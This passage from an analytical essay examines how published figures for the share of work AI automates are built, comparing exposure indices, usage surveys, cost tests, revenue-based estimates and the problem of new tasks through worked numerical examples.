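Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, give a smaller figure, 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion. They started with more than 13,000 AI tools and used a language model to identify the human skills each tool covers, with people reviewing the results. They counted a skill as automatable if a language model can use some tool to do relevant work, then weighted the skills by importance in each occupation and by wages.

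A skill isn't a task, though. Suppose reading documents makes up a quarter of a negotiator's skills, and AI can read them. Under a simple version of this method, $200 of the $800 that employers pay for negotiation would count as exposed, even if AI couldn't conduct any part of a negotiation by itself.

Chopra and colleagues say that their index shows where AI's abilities overlap with people's, and that it doesn't predict job losses or when companies will adopt AI. They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which doesn't show when an earthquake will happen. But they also call it the share of tasks that are "technically automatable", which makes it easy to mistake for an automation share.

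It is also hard to tell whether 11.7% is too high or too low. The researchers assume that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to others, which they say makes the index an upper bound. But they also call the result conservative because they count only tools that are ready for use.

The paper's checks don't settle whether its exposure scores measure what AI can do. One check sorted states into three groups, first by exposure and then by actual use of Claude, and 69% of states landed in the same group both times. However, that check used a narrower index of technology jobs, which covers only 2.2% of wages. Another check found that the skill data predict which occupations people move between, which is good evidence that the data describe human jobs well but little evidence about what AI can do.

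### Microsoft's score from real conversations

Tomlinson and colleagues use 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations from January to September 2024, rather than raters' judgments of what AI could do. Half of the conversations were chosen because users had given a thumbs up or down. GPT-4o matched each conversation to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, separately for what the user wanted and what the AI did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user is repairing equipment while the AI is explaining something.

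An activity adds to an occupation's "applicability score" only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. Its contribution is then

completion rate × scope × weight in the occupation

where scope is the fraction of conversations in which the AI shows that it can handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Suppose writing letters has a weight of 40% in a job, the AI completes 80% of the requests, and half of the conversations pass the test for scope. Letters then add 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the score. This doesn't mean that AI can do 16% of the job, because two of the three numbers are shares of conversations.

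The 0.05% cutoff is another reason not to treat the score as a share of work. The researchers chose it to leave as few occupations as possible with all or none of their activities covered, which makes occupations easier to tell apart. Other cutoffs give very different scores but a similar order, so the researchers consider comparisons between occupations more meaningful than the scores themselves. It is reasonable to say that AI was more applicable to media and communication workers (0.38) than to home health aides and nursing assistants (0.04), but adding up the scores would not give the share of American work that AI can do.

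The scores also rose during the nine months, mainly because people used Copilot for a wider variety of things. A score based on use can therefore go up even if the AI hasn't improved.

Headlines such as Windows Central's *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles* (2025) still appeared. The researchers responded in Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement* that they had drawn no conclusions about jobs disappearing and had warned in the paper against drawing any.

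### Do the scores agree?

Many exposure scores rank occupations in a similar order. The employment-weighted correlation between Microsoft's scores and the 2023 exposure scores is 0.73. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored tasks on features such as how much training data exists and how much unwritten knowledge they need, and found a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 scores. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between a language-model exposure score and an older index that links AI's progress to human abilities. But Schaal cites a correlation of only 0.31 between that older index and one based on the text of AI patents.

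Two sets of scores can be perfectly correlated and still have different averages. If one rater gives three occupations 10%, 20% and 30%, and another gives them 20%, 40% and 60%, the correlation is 1 but the second average is twice the first. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three newer AI models applied the 2023 rubric and produced a 3.6-fold spread in average exposure.

The credit for software that doesn't exist yet can matter even more. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven AI models rate the tasks again, using an updated rubric, recent news and research, and information about workplaces. They then counted the Americans in occupations with scores above 0.5:

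| Credit for tasks that need extra software or image capabilities | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The new ratings more than double the number of exposed workers if unrealised potential gets no credit, and reduce the number by a third if it gets full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right credit, because it depends on how much of that potential someone wants to count as exposure today.

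### Do they predict who uses AI?

Exposure scores predict AI use to some extent. In the national survey by Bick and colleagues, they explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on the score, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. If each score is the only predictor, these figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

Clerical workers tend to use AI less than their exposure scores would suggest, possibly because of privacy and compliance rules, while people with more freedom in how they work tend to use it more. These gaps don't necessarily mean the raters misjudged the technology, since a bank may forbid its clerks to use AI that could do their work well.

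The scores succeed partly because they separate office work from physical work, which is fairly easy. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares a 2026 rating of AI's capabilities with actual use of Claude. The correlation is 0.60 across all occupations, but 0.48 among cognitive ones.

Mouchel and colleagues found a similar problem with the 2023 scores. In a random pair of tasks, one that people use Claude for and one that they don't, the first has the higher score about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Among tasks that the original raters considered exposed, the figure is 54%, barely better than chance. Even the 77% is inflated, because Anthropic's measure of use leaves out any task that the 2023 ratings classed as unexposed.

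### Rankings and upper bounds

Exposure scores are still useful to someone who only needs a ranking, such as a government deciding which occupations to study first. Rankings can also be similar across raters. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares ratings of 894 occupations by three recent AI models from different companies and finds strong agreement in the rankings, though some occupations get quite different scores.

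The broad measure can also serve as a rough upper bound on full automation. If AI can do a task alone at equal quality, it can also halve the time a person spends on it, so the task should count as exposed. If the human raters were right, AI could have fully automated at most 47% of O*NET's tasks in 2023, even with the extra software they imagined. This limit is weak, but it would rule out a claim that AI could have fully automated 80% of them. The measure doesn't limit the total time saved, because a task that AI speeds up by 40% scores zero.

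The bound can fail once AI improves. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) calls old scores "dated measurements of a moving capability frontier". AI systems can now browse the web and operate digital tools, so some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 no longer do. The narrow measure of about 15% is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do today without extra software.

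The broad measure should stay accurate for longer because it already allows for that software, but it can also go out of date. Raters using the 2023 rubric had to assume that AI couldn't take in video. They would probably have labelled an inspection unexposed if it depended on watching a machine run, but AI that understands video might now be able to do it.

New ratings can also lower the ceiling. In one version of the index by Mouchel and colleagues, adjusted to match Claude use, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. The score fell because the new raters had different instructions and gave more weight to the live, in-person parts of the job, not because AI has become worse at transcription since 2023. If 0.21 is too low, it isn't an upper bound.

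### A test for any published percentage

A reader can test a percentage by trying to complete one sentence: "According to [whom], [which AI] could [do what] for x% of [what]." For the figures above, the answers are:

| Figure | According to whom? | Which AI? | Could do what? | For a share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47%, Eloundou and colleagues | Human raters | Language models of early 2023, plus imagined software | Halve the time | O*NET tasks |
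| 40%, Arnon | Ratings from the 2024 exposure study | Generative AI | Complete at least half of a task | Labour income, with partial credit |
| 11.7%, Chopra and colleagues | A language model, with human review | Tools available in 2025 | Perform a skill | Wages, divided among skills |
| 0.38, Tomlinson and colleagues | GPT-4o, from user conversations | Bing Copilot in 2024 | Help with or perform an activity | Nothing, because it is an index |

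A figure may be an automation share if it measures whether AI could do whole tasks, but not if it measures whether AI could help with them, speed them up or perform a skill. Even when the figure covers whole tasks, the reader should check whether anyone gave AI the work and examined the result, or whether a rater only read a description of it.

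## What AI can do, what pays, and what is in use

AI may do a task well in a trial long before it saves employers any work. To save work, it also has to handle real cases, cost less than the person it replaces, and become part of someone's routine. A figure for "tasks automated" can refer to any of these stages.

In the five-task economy, the automated share can fall a long way even when the task list and weights stay the same. In trials, AI does data entry and customer correspondence, which account for $1,200 of the $4,000 wage bill. Suppose that with real customers, AI is reliable only for routine letters, which take 20 of the 30 hours spent on correspondence. Connecting it to customer records costs $450, but those letters cost only $400 in wages, so using AI saves money only on data entry. The clerks who use it handle half the data entry, and they still spend two thirds of their old hours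 checking the results.

| Test | Work that passes | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do it in a trial | Data entry and correspondence, $1,200 | 30% |
| AI can do it reliably at work | Data entry and routine letters, $1,000 | 25% |
| It pays | Data entry, $600 | 15% |
| Some workers use it | Half the data entry, $300 | 7.5% |
| It has replaced human labour | A third of that half, $100 | 2.5% |

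*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) describes a similar sequence of layers, which it calls approximately nested: what AI can do, what is available as a usable tool, what people use, and what they delegate. AI can also pass one test in the table while failing another, since people use unreliable AI and check its work, and companies pay for AI that loses them money.

### From trials to daily work

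The best trial results are 84.9% for single deliverables (GPT-5.5) and 15.8% for whole freelance projects (Fable 5). Both tests weight every item equally, so neither result is a share of wages.

Reliability is harder to reduce to a percentage. If a firm sends 2,000 AI-written letters a week and 95% are right, 100 go out wrong, and nobody knows which ones. That may be fine for thank-you notes but not for letters that promise refunds. The required accuracy therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

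A measure can give partial credit for tasks that AI sometimes fails. In its January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) weighted job coverage by Claude's success rate and by each task's importance. A 90% success rate would then earn most of the credit for a task, even if a person had to check every result to catch the failures.

Another approach is to ask users, as Anthropic (2026) did in a survey linked to Claude usage data. About 9,700 people estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the share Anthropic sees people using Claude for, and lower than the share a language model could theoretically speed up. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. Roughly 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared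 with 4% of American workers, so the results can't be used as a national estimate, and no other source seems to have a good one.

How much time AI saves also depends on the workplace. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26% of American adults who use AI at work say a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff may have better tools or more suitable tasks, but their company has also reorganised itself around AI.

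### When automation pays

The best-known estimate of what pays comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). Maja Svanberg and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared the cost of computer vision systems with the wages they would save. Automation was worthwhile for 23% of the wages paid for tasks that computer vision could do. Acemoglu later applied this percentage to AI in general, though it came from visual tasks alone.

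Firm size affects whether automation pays, because training a system costs the same however much a firm uses it. Suppose a firm pays $50,000 a year to train and maintain an inspection system, and $1 to run it for every hour of human inspection it replaces. If inspectors earn $21 an hour, the firm saves $20 an hour and breaks even at 2,500 hours a year. A firm with 1,000 hours of inspection would lose $30,000, while one with 10,000 hours would gain $150,000. If the fixed cost halved, the break-even point would fall to 1,250 hours, and smaller firms would start to automate.

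Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, build this into a model of computer vision. They estimate training and running costs from an experiment and use American data from 2023. They project that, as computing gets cheaper, automation will reach 23% of firms by 2035, and that these firms will account for 60% of employment. The firms that automate would therefore be about five times as large, on average, as the others.

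The two 23% figures are unrelated, since one is a share of wages and the other a share of firms. The 60% doesn't measure how much work is automated, because it could include a large company's entire staff even if the company automated only a few visual tasks.

Lashkari and colleagues find that scale explains about 63% of the differences between tasks in how well AI competes with people. They also project that labour's share of income will fall and then recover. At first, firms can easily substitute AI for people, so as AI gets cheaper they shift spending from wages to AI. Later, substitution gets harder, and further price cuts reduce what firms spend on AI relative to wages.

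The projection may underestimate automation if firms can buy a general model that already understands images. In Li and colleagues' study, sharing systems raised the proportion of visual work worth automating from 10.8% to 99.6%.

The gap between what AI can do and what it can do profitably is even wider for robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do, mostly in limited settings, about three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which take up 34% of all working hours. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. The study covers about 19,000 tasks in 900 occupations and accounts for working time and employment, according to Choi (2026) in the South Korean outlet iNews24. If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, the share of job tasks on which robots can compete on cost will take around 40 years to rise from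 0.3% to 10%.

For example, robots with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the results. Choi reports that automating these other tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

Many of these costs don't apply to software, so the robot figures are a poor guide to office work. For language models, the larger expenses are often connecting the AI to a firm's records and checking its output, and these vary by employer. That may be why there is no equally broad estimate of how much cognitive work would be profitable to automate.

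### Widespread but shallow

The evidence on use is better, especially from the national survey by Bick and colleagues. Each round surveys about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online, and the researchers weight the answers to match official statistics on the population and its jobs. Nearly 14,000 workers answered the questions about tasks across four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw ten activities for their occupation and selected the ones they do, an average of 4.7. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers doing it who say generative AI regularly helps them with it.

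By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024, according to Bick and colleagues. They call its use widespread but shallow:

| Adoption rate | Share of occupations | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | Over 80% | Over 40% |
| Above 50% | 40% | Under 3% |
| Above 70% | 16% | None |

The highest rate for any task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody in the survey reported using AI to drive trucks or to collect biological specimens from patients.

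Taking the midpoint of each ten-point band in the published distribution of adoption rates gives an estimated average of about 20%, so AI regularly helps with roughly one in five of the tasks workers say they do. Because somewhat under half of workers use AI at all, those who do must use it for nearly half their main tasks. The survey counts people and not hours, so a task that fills most of someone's week counts the same as one that takes an afternoon. It also misses AI that workers don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions.

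Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the person than on the task. Knowing the task explains about 11% of the variation in use, while knowing both the task and the person explains 44%. Age, education, race and sex account for little of the difference between people. Experience seems to be one reason for it. Among current users, people who already used AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. The earlier users may have been keener from the start, but two further tests by Bick and colleagues also suggest that people learn from using AI on one task and then try it on others. If so, use could keep rising for years even if AI stopped improving.

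Other data also show shallow use. LeadDev's *What 15 million Gemini conversations tell us about AI at work* (2026) describes a Google study in which the median occupation that had adopted AI used it for 21% of its tasks. In a Census Bureau survey reported by TechInformed, 57% of the firms that used AI in any business function used it in no more than three. That survey counts a small shop and a large bank equally, so it is a poor measure of how many workers are affected.

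Bick and colleagues give a formula for how AI adoption affects output. For each task, they multiply its share of all work, the share of workers who use AI for it, and those workers' productivity gain, then add up the results. The adoption rate is only the second of these three numbers. If correspondence makes up 15% of work, half the clerks use AI for it, and they get 40% more done, output rises by 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 3%.

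### Theoretical coverage and observed use

In March 2026, Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could theoretically speed up with the tasks people use Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical jobs, the theoretical share was 94% and the observed share was 33%.

The 94% is the middle exposure measure of Eloundou and colleagues, averaged by working time.

A task counts towards the 33% only if it has some theoretical exposure and appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. Anthropic gives a task full credit when Claude automates it and half credit when Claude works on it with a person. It then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time they take, and averages the occupations, weighted by employment.

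Suppose employers in the five-task economy send all their data entry to Claude, and some programmers ask Claude for help. If both tasks pass the traffic threshold, data entry contributes 30 hours and software contributes 10, half of its 20, so the observed figure is 40%. The figure would be the same whether a tenth of the programmers used Claude or all of them did, as long as the tenth produced enough traffic to pass the threshold.

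The 33% is therefore not the share of computing work that Claude does. It could overstate that share, because a task counts once it has enough traffic, but it also leaves out all use of other companies' AI. The gap between 33% and 94% also isn't all unused potential. If people used Claude for every task but always worked alongside it, the observed figure would be only 50%.

Part of the gap comes from slow adoption. Raters judged that AI could speed up authorising drug refills, for example, but Anthropic hadn't seen Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks can all keep a feasible task out of the data. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, and 30% of workers had jobs with no coverage. The June edition of Anthropic's index added the survey of users but didn't update the coverage figures.

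### Why use is not replacement

Anthropic puts the coverage of data entry clerks at 67%, but only 27% of the clerks surveyed by Bick and colleagues use generative AI at work. These figures could both be right, because a company can send its documents straight to Claude through its own software, without involving a clerk. A survey of clerks wouldn't detect this, and if AI took over data entry completely, there would be no clerks left to survey.

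Conversely, every lawyer in the country could use AI to look up clauses, giving an adoption rate of 100%, while law firms employed as many lawyers for as many hours as before.

Lee and colleagues look for firmer evidence that people have handed work over. From GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they collected about 888,000 files that instruct AI agents how to carry out routines. They measured how closely the files' descriptions matched O*NET's tasks. Writing such a file takes more commitment than asking a chatbot a question, but the files don't show how often the routines run or whether anyone checks the results. The people who share them are also unusually technical. Lee and colleagues use the resulting index to compare occupations and don't treat it as a share of work.

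A direct measure of replacement would compare the human time behind each unit of output with the time it took in the base year:

share replaced = 1 − (human hours per unit now / human hours per unit in the base year)

Suppose clerks used to write 300 letters in 30 hours, or six minutes each, and with AI now write 400 in 24 hours, or 3.6 minutes each. AI has replaced 40% of the labour in each letter, though total hours have fallen by only 20%. The 40% figure holds only if the letters are equally good and nothing else has made the clerks faster. Few employers record the hours spent on each task, so nobody can yet do this calculation for the whole economy.

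The available evidence is indirect and comes from hiring and unemployment. In interviews by Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. AI can still replace a lot of labour this way. If 10% of a company's clerks leave each year and it hires no new ones, it will have 41% fewer clerks after five years without any layoffs.

Anthropic's March study found no clear increase in unemployment since late 2022 among the quarter of workers with the highest coverage, relative to workers with none. The method may have missed differences smaller than about one percentage point. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Some of these young people may have taken other jobs or gone back to school.

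Unemployment is a better measure of harm to workers than of how much of their work AI has taken over. If displaced clerks find other work quickly, as Davidson's model assumes, AI could take over all data entry while the unemployment rate stayed the same.

### Putting the figures side by side

| Test | Current figure | List of tasks | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do in a trial | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | Deliverables from 44 mostly digital occupations | Equal |
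| Can do in a trial | 15.8% (Fable 5) | 240 freelance projects | Equal |
| Can do reliably at work | None for the whole economy | | |
| Pays | 10.8% (Li and colleagues) | 420 visual tasks, with each firm building its own AI | Labour costs |
| Pays | 0.3% (Anthropic, robots) | About 19,000 tasks in all occupations | Working time |
| In use | About 20% (estimated from Bick and colleagues) | Main activities of each occupation | People who do the task |
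| In use | 33% (Anthropic) | Tasks in computer and mathematical jobs | Working time and employment |
| Has replaced labour | None for the whole economy | | |

In the five-task economy, the drop from 30% to 2.5% came entirely from changing the test. The rows here also differ in their task lists and weights. The 20% includes nurses and truck drivers, while the 84.9% covers only digital work chosen to suit a test, so the 65-point gap between them doesn't measure how much of what AI can do is going unused.

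### Davidson's money test in late 2026

Davidson's comparison with the AI market gives another estimate of the share. If 1% of tasks is worth $500 billion a year, dividing annual AI revenue by $500 billion gives the percentage automated. Revenue totals depend on what is included, but a rough guess for late 2026 is $200 billion a year, counting what customers pay for AI models and for software built on them. That gives 0.4%, and the result would still be under 1% if revenue were twice as high. The total excludes sales of AI chips because AI companies buy chips to provide the services that customers pay for.

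The test assumes that customers pay a dollar for every dollar of labour that AI replaces, and that all revenue comes from replacing labour. Neither is likely. A more general version is

share = (revenue × fraction that replaces paid work) / (price of AI per dollar of wages replaced × world wage bill)

With revenue of $200 billion and a wage bill of $50 trillion, the result depends heavily on the other two numbers:

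| Fraction of revenue that replaces paid work | Price per dollar of wages replaced | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | 0.4% |
| 25% | $0.50 | 0.2% |
| 50% | $0.10 | 2% |
| 50% | $0.02 | 10% |

AI revenue understates the share of tasks automated when competition makes AI much cheaper than people, or when firms run free models on their own computers. The price of AI per dollar of wages also varies widely between tasks. In Anthropic's June data, conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as much computing as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

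Revenue can overstate the share of tasks automated because people buy AI for purposes other than automating existing work. Around 35% of weekday conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products are personal, rising to nearly half at weekends. Companies also pay for experiments that save no labour, and for work they would never have hired a person to do. An analyst would double-count revenue by adding what a law firm pays for AI software to what the software company pays for the model inside it.

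The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the employment evidence, at least for the United States, because a loss of a tenth of all paid work would probably be visible in the data. But none of the rows measures what AI could do if employers adopted it. Davidson's share includes work that organisations could hand over to AI within a year but haven't, and that work brings in no AI revenue. A low result in the money test is therefore decent evidence that AI hasn't yet replaced much labour, but only weak evidence about its capabilities.

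### Which test suits which forecast

A forecast of capability should use trials, preferably with the kinds of messy files, unclear instructions and long projects found in real jobs. Adoption is the wrong measure of capability. If the worry is that someone could use AI to design a weapon, it doesn't matter that most chemists haven't tried it. Profit is also a poor test, because AI that is too expensive to replace a clerk may still be cheap enough for a government or a criminal with an important goal.

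Forecasting wages, employment or GDP over the next few years requires knowing how much human time AI has replaced and how fast that is changing. Adoption rates can help if they come with estimates of time saved. For longer-term forecasts, the share of tasks that are profitable to automate is more useful, because it suggests where adoption could go once firms have had time to reorganise.

Davidson's "readily automate" falls between these two uses, since it covers work that employers could hand over to AI but may not have. It is reasonable for estimating how much AI could soon be worth, but in an equation for this year's GDP it will give too high a figure whenever adoption lags.

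The feedback loop in a takeoff model depends on how much work AI does inside the companies that develop it, and an economy-wide average of 20% is a poor guide to that. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents' hours outnumbered employees' by 6 to 1 by August 2026, so the agents did 86% of the work if all hours count equally. But an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, and even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the company gets from its agents. For a takeoff model, the more useful figure would be how much faster research goes with the agents than without them.

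## New tasks and a changing list

Hardly anybody spent time reading AI agents' output in 2020, so this work has almost no weight in Davidson's measure. AI could reach 100% on a 2020 task list while people were still doing work that the list leaves out.

An analyst can avoid this by using a current list of the tasks that people and machines do today. But current lists have their own problems, and the two kinds of list can give very different percentages for the same AI.

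### One economy, four answers

In the five-task economy, data entry and customer correspondence used to take 60 hours and cost $1,200. Suppose AI now does both for a total of $60, and the clerks spend their 60 hours on a new task, checking AI's output, at $30 an hour. Software, legal analysis and negotiation stay the same. People still work 100 hours, and their total pay rises from $4,000 to $4,600.

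| List and weights | Calculation | Automation share |
|---|---|---|
| Original five tasks, by original wages | $1,200 of $4,000 | 30% |
| Current six tasks, by count | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Current six tasks, by current spending | $60 of $4,660 | 1.3% |
| Tasks that people now do for pay | $0 of $4,600 | 0% |

The share of current spending is low because the AI is cheap. If it cost $600 instead of $60, the share would be 11.5%, so this measure rises when AI charges more for the same work. The last row is always zero because a task leaves the list as soon as AI takes it over. It would still be zero if AI took over software next year and the programmers moved to other work.

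Analysts could disagree about whether checking is a new task. The employer used to pay $1,200 and now pays $1,860, which makes sense only if checked work is worth more, perhaps because nobody checked the clerks' letters before. An analyst could instead treat checking as the unfinished part of data entry and correspondence. Those two tasks would then take as much human time as before, so a score based on time saved would be 0% even on the original list.

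### How much new work appears

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat automation and new tasks as opposing forces. Their tasks lie along a line from N − 1 to N, with the tasks that suit people best at the top. Machines do everything below a point I. Automation raises I, while new tasks raise N and push the same number of old tasks off the bottom, so the list always has a length of 1. The automation share on the current list is

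share = I − (N − 1)

Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.3, so machines do 30% of the tasks. If N and I both rise by 0.7, the current list runs from 0.7 to 1.7 and machines do everything up to 1.0. Machines still do 30% of the current list, but they now do all of the original one, so a forecaster using the original list would report complete automation.

In this kind of model, steady growth with a stable share of income for labour requires new tasks to make up for the ones people lose. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate the effects of losing and gaining tasks from data on 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours per adult fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. These figures only compare groups, so they can't show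 whether new tasks made up for automation in the whole economy.

The best-known figure on new work comes from *New Frontiers* (2024), in which David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. This is good evidence that work changes a great deal over a lifetime, but it doesn't measure the share of tasks that are new, because titles and tasks can change separately. A social media manager writes advertisements and answers complaints, which people already did in 1940, while a nurse who starts to monitor patients by video has a new task but the same title.

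Davidson guesses that more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700 have been automated. This guess covers a much longer period, but it isn't based on a calculation. If it is right, a fixed list of tasks from 1700 would now be more than 80% automated, even though most adults still work for a living.

### Matching an old list to a new one

New tasks are hard to identify by comparing lists from different years, because many entries differ only in wording.

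Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, extracted 114,873 task entries from the 1977 edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles and 20,024 from the 2018 release of O*NET, which replaced the Dictionary. Most of this drop of more than 80% probably comes from the level of detail rather than from work disappearing, since the older source has 12,374 occupation codes and the newer one 974.

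They read through samples of similar entries and found four patterns:

| Pattern | Entry in 1977 | Counterpart in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Counting bananas | Counting or weighing items and bundling them |
| Consolidation | Reading a work order for the tolerances of a customer's tubes | Reading a work order for the processes and materials it requires |
| Split | Fitting custom equipment to change a car's appearance | One entry for agreeing on the changes, another for fitting equipment |
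| Removal | Hanging a test skein on the board for its furnace | None |

An entry that appears only in 2018 counts as an addition. There were too many entries to sort by hand, so a language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, compared each one with the most similar entries on the other list. This comparison needs some judgement. The two counting tasks in the banana example score below 0.6 on a common measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, so a simple cutoff could record one task as lost and the other as new.

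Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon also separate tasks that are new to an occupation from tasks that are new to the whole economy. If accountants start writing computer programs, for example, the task is new to their occupation but not to the economy. Only the economy-wide changes were clearly linked to wages. An extra 10 percentage points of tasks new to the economy in an occupation went with about 1.1 points more wage growth between 1980 and 2018, while an extra 10 points of tasks that vanished from the economy went with about 0.6 points less. The link between new tasks and wages may largely reflect changes in who does the jobs, because it is no longer statistically significant once wages are adjusted for workers' schooling, age, sex and race.

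The paper doesn't give a total for each pattern, so it doesn't provide the share of 2018 tasks that were new. A task removed from the list wasn't necessarily automated. The factory that hung up test skeins may have closed, or customers may have stopped buying its product. An analyst who uses the 1977 list has to decide whether work that nobody wants any more should score 1, score 0 or come off the list.

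The same caution applies to smaller revisions. The number of task statements in O*NET has fallen since release 24.1. Its editors may have merged entries or removed more tasks than they added, or some work may have disappeared.

### An index-number problem

Statisticians have long had the same difficulty measuring inflation. They compare the cost of a basket of goods in two different years, and the result depends on whether the basket contains what people bought in the first year or the second. Economists call this an index-number problem.

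Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, apply the idea to time. Let x0 be how often a person did each task before having AI and x1 how often afterwards. Let t0 and t1 be the hours that the task takes each time without and with AI. They define two measures, adding up over all tasks:

speed-up on old tasks = sum(t0 × x0) / sum(t1 × x0)

speed-up on new tasks = sum(t0 × x1) / sum(t1 × x1)

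"New tasks" here means whatever mix of work the person does after getting AI, including any old tasks that are still part of it.

Suppose an analyst spends 40 hours a week writing reports and making charts. A report takes an hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a chart from four hours to one.

| | Reports | Charts | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
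| Week before AI | 32 | 2 | 40 | 34 | 1.18 |
| Week after AI | 20 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |

The value of the analyst's work has risen by a factor of between 1.18 and 2.5. With AI, the old mix takes 34 hours, so the analyst could have done 1.18 times as much of everything in a 40-hour week. The analyst chose a different mix, which must therefore be worth at least 1.18 times as much as the old one. Without AI, 40 hours would have been enough for only 40% of the new mix. The analyst preferred the old mix at the time, so it must be worth at least 40% as much as the new mix, which means the new mix is worth at most 2.5 times as much as the old one.

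This argument assumes that people choose the most valuable mix they can, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The second assumption is doubtful if clients have no use for a second set of charts.

The exact gain depends on how the analyst values the work. If a week's work is worth (√reports + √charts)², both mixes in the table are the best available, and the value rises from 50 to 80, a factor of 1.6.

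Both measures convert directly into automation shares, because the share of human time saved is 1 − 1/speed-up. AI has saved 15% of the time needed for the old list and 60% of the time needed for the new one, and both figures are correct.

Averaging the weights can work better than choosing between the lists. Charts took up 20% of the analyst's time before AI and 50% afterwards. Hulten's theorem gives a gain of 4^0.2, or 1.32, with the first weight alone, and 4^0.35, or 1.62, with the average of the two, 35%. The true gain is 1.6. Statisticians use similar averages for prices, but they have to wait for the later year's weights, which forecasters don't have.

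The speed-up on new tasks differs most from the speed-up on old tasks for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which people would not do without AI because they take too long. One of the two writers began building personal apps only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Suppose an app would take 200 hours without AI and takes one hour with it, but is worth only three hours of ordinary work. Someone who spends 39 hours on ordinary work and one on an app does tasks that would take 239 hours without AI. The speed-up on new tasks is therefore 239/40, or about 6, and by that measure AI has automated 83% of the week's work. The speed-up on old tasks is 1, and the week's work is worth 42/40 as much as before, a gain of 5%.

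They suspect that such tasks are common and partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive with AI while economic growth remains modest. They don't test this with data, but the possibility is a good reason to distrust any percentage based only on what people now use AI for.

The second measure can't be calculated for a task like checking AI's output. Without AI there would be nothing to check, so t0 is undefined. The first measure can still be calculated. The original five tasks took people 100 hours and now take them 40, a speed-up of 2.5, which matches the automation share of 60% by hours.

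Statistical agencies also update their baskets regularly and link the results. An analyst could do the same with tasks by estimating each year what fraction of that year's human work AI took over. If the fraction were 10% a year, the linked share would reach 65% after ten years and 88% after twenty, even if new tasks kept everyone fully employed. The linked share is a reasonable measure of the pace of automation, but it is less suitable for measuring the length of a takeoff because it reaches 100% only if, in some year, AI takes over everything that people still do.

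### Fitting new tasks into Davidson's list

Davidson's workaround is to keep the 2020 list, count a new human task as a new use of an unautomated one, and lower ρ. Lowering ρ makes tasks poorer substitutes for each other, so the unautomated tasks on the old list become more important.

This works only partly in the five-task economy. In Davidson's model, the clerks' 60 freed hours would go to software, legal analysis and negotiation, raising the time spent on them from 40 hours to 100. In the example, the hours go to checking instead. To match that, the automated tasks' share of spending in the model would have to fall from 30% to 1.3%. The price of automated work has dropped by 95%, but if other prices stay the same and ρ has Davidson's best-guess value of −0.5, the share falls only to about 14%. Lowering ρ reduces the share further, but never below 2.1%, which is $60 of the $2,860 now spent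 on the original five tasks.

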